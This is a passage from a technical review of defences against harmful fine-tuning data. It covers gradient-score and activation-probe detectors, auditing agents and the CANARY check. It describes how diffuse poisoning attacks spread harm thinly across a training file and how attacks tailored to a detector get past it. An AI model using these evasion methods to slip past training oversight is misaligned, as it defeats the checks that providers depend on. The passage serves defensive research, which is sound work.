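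Davies and colleagues class these attacks as "diffuse threats", in which many acceptable actions add up to an unacceptable result. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, they suggest that researchers concentrate on defences that judge many items together. That won't be easy, because in another experiment the attack lost little accuracy when it was spread more thinly, which makes a suspicious pattern harder to find in any part of the file.

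### What the argument means for gradient scores

Davies and colleagues didn't test a detector that uses gradients. Such a detector measures how an example would change the model rather than what the example contains, so it can catch harmless-looking text that a content filter has to pass. GradShield caught the "always obey" examples this way. But the argument concerns replies that the original model could easily have produced, and an ordinary assistant would be unlikely to write replies like those in the "always obey" examples, so GradShield's success is not a counterexample.

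A gradient score is also pointwise if the provider computes it once, with fixed weights, and applies a threshold to each example. The score

s(z) = g(z) · g(h)

depends only on the example z, the harmful reference h and the weights. An honest customer and an attacker who upload the same example get the same score, so the argument applies to this kind of detector too.

It doesn't apply to the sum of the scores. By the rule for small training steps, training on N examples changes the loss on the harmful reference by about

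−η Σ s(zᵢ) = −ηN × (average score)

A file that makes the harmful answer much more likely must have a positive average score, even if no single score stands out.

Suppose the scores of honest examples follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the provider flags every example above 2. It will flag 2.3% of an honest file. If an attacker's examples have an average of 0.1 and the same spread, it will flag only 2.9% of them. But the average of 1,000 independent scores has a standard error of 0.032, so the average for an attacker's file of that size would be about three standard errors too high. A provider that checked the file's average would have good reason to investigate.

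Real files would be harder to judge because honest ones don't all average zero. The Alpaca dataset, for example, weakens refusals although nobody designed it to. If the averages of honest files vary by 0.2, an average of 0.1 is unremarkable, however many examples the file contains.

The sum also measures only the effect that the provider chose as its reference. An attack might teach a model to pass on forbidden information without making it more willing to answer plain harmful requests. If the reference represents compliance with such requests, the single scores and their sum could all be close to zero. To choose a better reference, the provider would need some idea of what the attacker was trying to teach.

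Some effects don't show up in gradients until training has begun. Gradients computed before training on insecure code only weakly linked that code to the harmful answers it later caused. Methods such as SafeGrad partly avoid this problem by recomputing the comparison at every step. They also aren't strictly pointwise, since the weights at each step depend on all the earlier examples. There seems to be no published test of these methods, or of summed scores, against the attacks that Davies and colleagues describe.

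### Attackers who know about the detector

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tailored attacks to each detector they tested. GradSafe caught 12% of the attacks tailored to it on Llama-2 7B and none on Vicuna 7B. Three detectors that read activations caught between 0% and 28% of theirs.

So detectors that read other internal signals can have the same weakness, and a provider can't avoid it just by switching signals. The test assumed an attacker with full access to the model and the detector, which is realistic for open weights but too pessimistic for a company that keeps both private. Some detectors also do better. Gradient Cuff resisted one adapted attack in a test by its designers, Hu and colleagues, though fluent rewriting got past it more often. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose a detector that follows a prompt's activations from layer to layer. It still caught 76% of tailored attacks on Llama-2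 and 85% on Vicuna, but they chose those attacks themselves, and another team might find stronger ones.

### Reading activations instead

A provider can read a model's activations without a backward pass, and recent work suggests that they can be used to tell harmful requests from harmless ones even after the model has stopped refusing.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested this on four families of small models, with between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. Each family had a raw version, a safety-tuned version and an "abliterated" version, whose weights somebody had edited to remove refusals. Llorente-Saguer ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests through each model, averaged the activations of each group at one layer, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction w. The score of a new request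 with activations a is

score = a · w

If the harmful requests averaged (3, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2), w would be (1, 0) after scaling to length 1, and the score would be the first entry. A detector like this is called a linear probe. The figures below come from a refined version that adjusts w so that harmful requests score above harmless ones more often. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests caught at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless ones.

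| Model family | AUC, raw | AUC, safety-tuned | AUC, refusals removed | Caught, safety-tuned | Caught, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 83% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 79% | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 86% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 77% | 74% |

The average AUC over all 12 models was 0.982. In three larger versions of Qwen3.5, with up to 9 billion parameters, it stayed between 0.98 and 0.99. Llorente-Saguer reports that removing refusals changed the AUC by no more than 0.003, but the detailed results show changes of up to 0.007, which is still small. The share of requests caught at the stricter threshold fell by 12 percentage points for Qwen2.5, although that estimate is very uncertain.

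These results fit the idea that a model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it. The probe also clearly outperformed GradSafe, which barely worked on a raw model. The probe adds about 4 milliseconds to a pass the model has to make anyway.

The test was easy, though, because all the prompts were single, cleanly written requests in English, with no jailbreaks, translations or long conversations. The harmful requests in the main collection also all ended with a full stop and the harmless ones usually didn't, so a detector using only the final punctuation would have had an AUC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer had to remove this cue, and other differences in style may remain. Those differences can't fully explain the results, because the probe still had an AUC of about 0.96 or more on harmful requests from two collections it wasn't fitted to, and it did well on XSTest's alarming but harmless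 questions.

Two text classifiers did better than the probe on the same prompts. At the 1% threshold, Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of the harmful requests and WildGuard more than 99%, compared with an average of 80% for the probe. Both have at least 7 billion parameters, so they take far more computation. A third classifier, ShieldGemma, had an AUC of 0.94 but caught only 30%. A detector with a high AUC can therefore still have a poor detection rate when a provider can tolerate few false alarms, and this applies to gradient detectors too.

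#### Different probes find different directions

Llorente-Saguer's measurements suggest that the probe's direction is not the model's only "harm" direction. One probe used the highest value that each activation reached anywhere in the request, and another used the values at the last position before the answer. Both worked well on the four safety-tuned models, but their directions were 73° apart on average (a cosine similarity of about 0.3). Removing the second probe's direction from the activations hardly affected the first kind of probe.

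A probe therefore finds a direction that works for one way of reading the activations, which may not be the direction the model uses to decide whether to refuse. Training can also move the probe's direction. In Gemma 3, safety tuning rotated it by 73°. A basic probe fitted to the raw model caught only 18% of harmful requests in the safety-tuned one, while a probe fitted to the safety-tuned model caught about 76%. Removing refusals moved the direction much less. A provider that relies on a probe should still refit it after each fine-tuning job, which takes little compute, or run it on a frozen copy, with the limits described above.

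#### Activations and gradients compared

GradSafe's AUPRC on XSTest can't be compared with the probe's AUC, because the models and prompts differ and the probe had 200 labelled examples while GradSafe had four. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison when they tested for false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because their test also included two more activation detectors, HiddenDetect and SaP.

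| Detector | Signal | GCG attacks caught | False alarms on alarming harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | gradients on the prompt | 90% | 12% |
| HiddenDetect | activations | 83% | 6% |
| SaP | activations | 73% | 3% |
| GradSafe | gradients on the weights | 71% | 9% |
| HSF | activations | 38% | 32% |

Two of the activation detectors beat GradSafe on both measures, but the third did much worse than either gradient detector. So whether activations work better than gradients depends a lot on how the detector reads them. Activations take less compute to read, and they also did better when researchers used them to filter ordinary training data.

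Some evidence comes from actual jailbreaks on a model whose refusals had been removed. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) looked for layers where the internal signals of jailbreaks differed most from those of harmless prompts. They then made an abliterated Llama 3.1 8B skip the layers that reacted most strongly to each prompt. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks and left the model's behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts. They had learned the patterns from the safety-tuned version, so some of the signal must carry over. But the blocking rate doesn't measure detection, because skipping layers can also stop an attack by making the answer worse. Disrupting 6% of harmless prompts would also be too much for most products.

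A gradient detector might still work on a model without refusals if it relied on the activations that are part of every weight gradient. But to justify the backward pass, it would have to find something that a probe on those activations misses, and nobody seems to have shown that.

### Checking the whole fine-tuning job

If harm can be spread over a file, it makes sense to check the file and the finished model together. The auditing agents that Egler and colleagues introduced in October 2025 do this and give each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. An agent can use what it learns from the file to test the model. For example, it can work out a cipher from the file and use it to question both the original and the fine-tuned model.

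The table shows how the detection rate depended on what the agent could do, with 20 audits of each model.

| What the auditor could do | Detected with no false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a standard set of harmful questions | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.76 |
| Read training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.85 |
| Read examples, question both models, run tailored tests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.87 |
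| The same, plus summaries of the whole file and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.81 |
| Combine ten audits, each limited to reading and questioning | 49.4% | 50.7% | 0.84 |

The third and fifth rows depend much less on a single false alarm than the headline figure of 56.2% does, so about half is a fairer estimate of what these auditors can detect. In the fifth row, another agent reviewed ten separate audits and could also investigate for itself. This raised detection without false alarms from 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools to 49.4%, but it takes more than ten times as much work.

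An auditor that detects half the attacks would still be hard to use alone. If malicious jobs are rare, most alarms will be false even at a 1% false positive rate, and an attacker whose job is blocked can try again.

The agents detected every kind of attack at least some of the time, including those that used ciphers. They had the most trouble with a file of number sequences written by a misaligned model, which contains nothing a reader would recognise as harmful. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect attackers to write files that confuse or mislead it.

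Parekh (2026) proposes a cheaper check in *CANARY*, a paper from June 2026. CANARY runs 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and compares their activations at one layer. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into separate features, helps to remove changes that reflect only writing style. The score for a prompt is the squared length of what remains:

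S = ‖filtered change in activations‖²

CANARY raises an alarm if the average score is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless fine-tuning. If scores follow a bell curve, the false positive rate is about 2.3%. The provider needs a trusted copy of the original model and some harmless fine-tuned models for comparison, but it doesn't need labelled harmful prompts.

Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into the training data of Qwen2.5 0.5B. The detector CANARY had an AUC of 1.000 even when 1% of the examples were harmful, and it detected all the contaminated models at the alarm threshold. A comparison method that checked the model's answers for harm detected nothing until 7.5% of the examples were harmful. Training on harmless legal text or random tokens didn't trigger CANARY, so it doesn't react to every change in the model.

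The other results are weaker than the abstract suggests. The AUC was about 0.82 on SmolLM2 1.7B with 5% harmful data, and between 0.82 and 0.86 on Qwen with a small LoRA adapter. The Qwen result is more worrying for fine-tuning APIs, which often train adapters. Parekh tested no model with more than about 2 billion parameters.

The perfect scores are also odd because the gap in activations between contaminated and clean models barely grew with the share of harmful data. It was 3.3 standard deviations with 1% harmful data and 3.7 with 20%, though twenty times as much harmful data should have moved the activations much further. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share of harmful data assumes the shift is proportional to that share, so it doesn't fit these results. Another team should repeat the experiment with other kinds of harm before a provider relies on the result.

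CANARY's prompts covered the same subject as the harmful data. A model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase might look normal on prompts without it, whereas an auditing agent that reads the training file might find the phrase. The two checks could therefore be combined, and the agent could use gradient scores to choose which examples to read first. Egler and colleagues' agents usually stopped after about 20 steps, so they could easily miss a few bad examples in a long file unless another model had summarised all of it.
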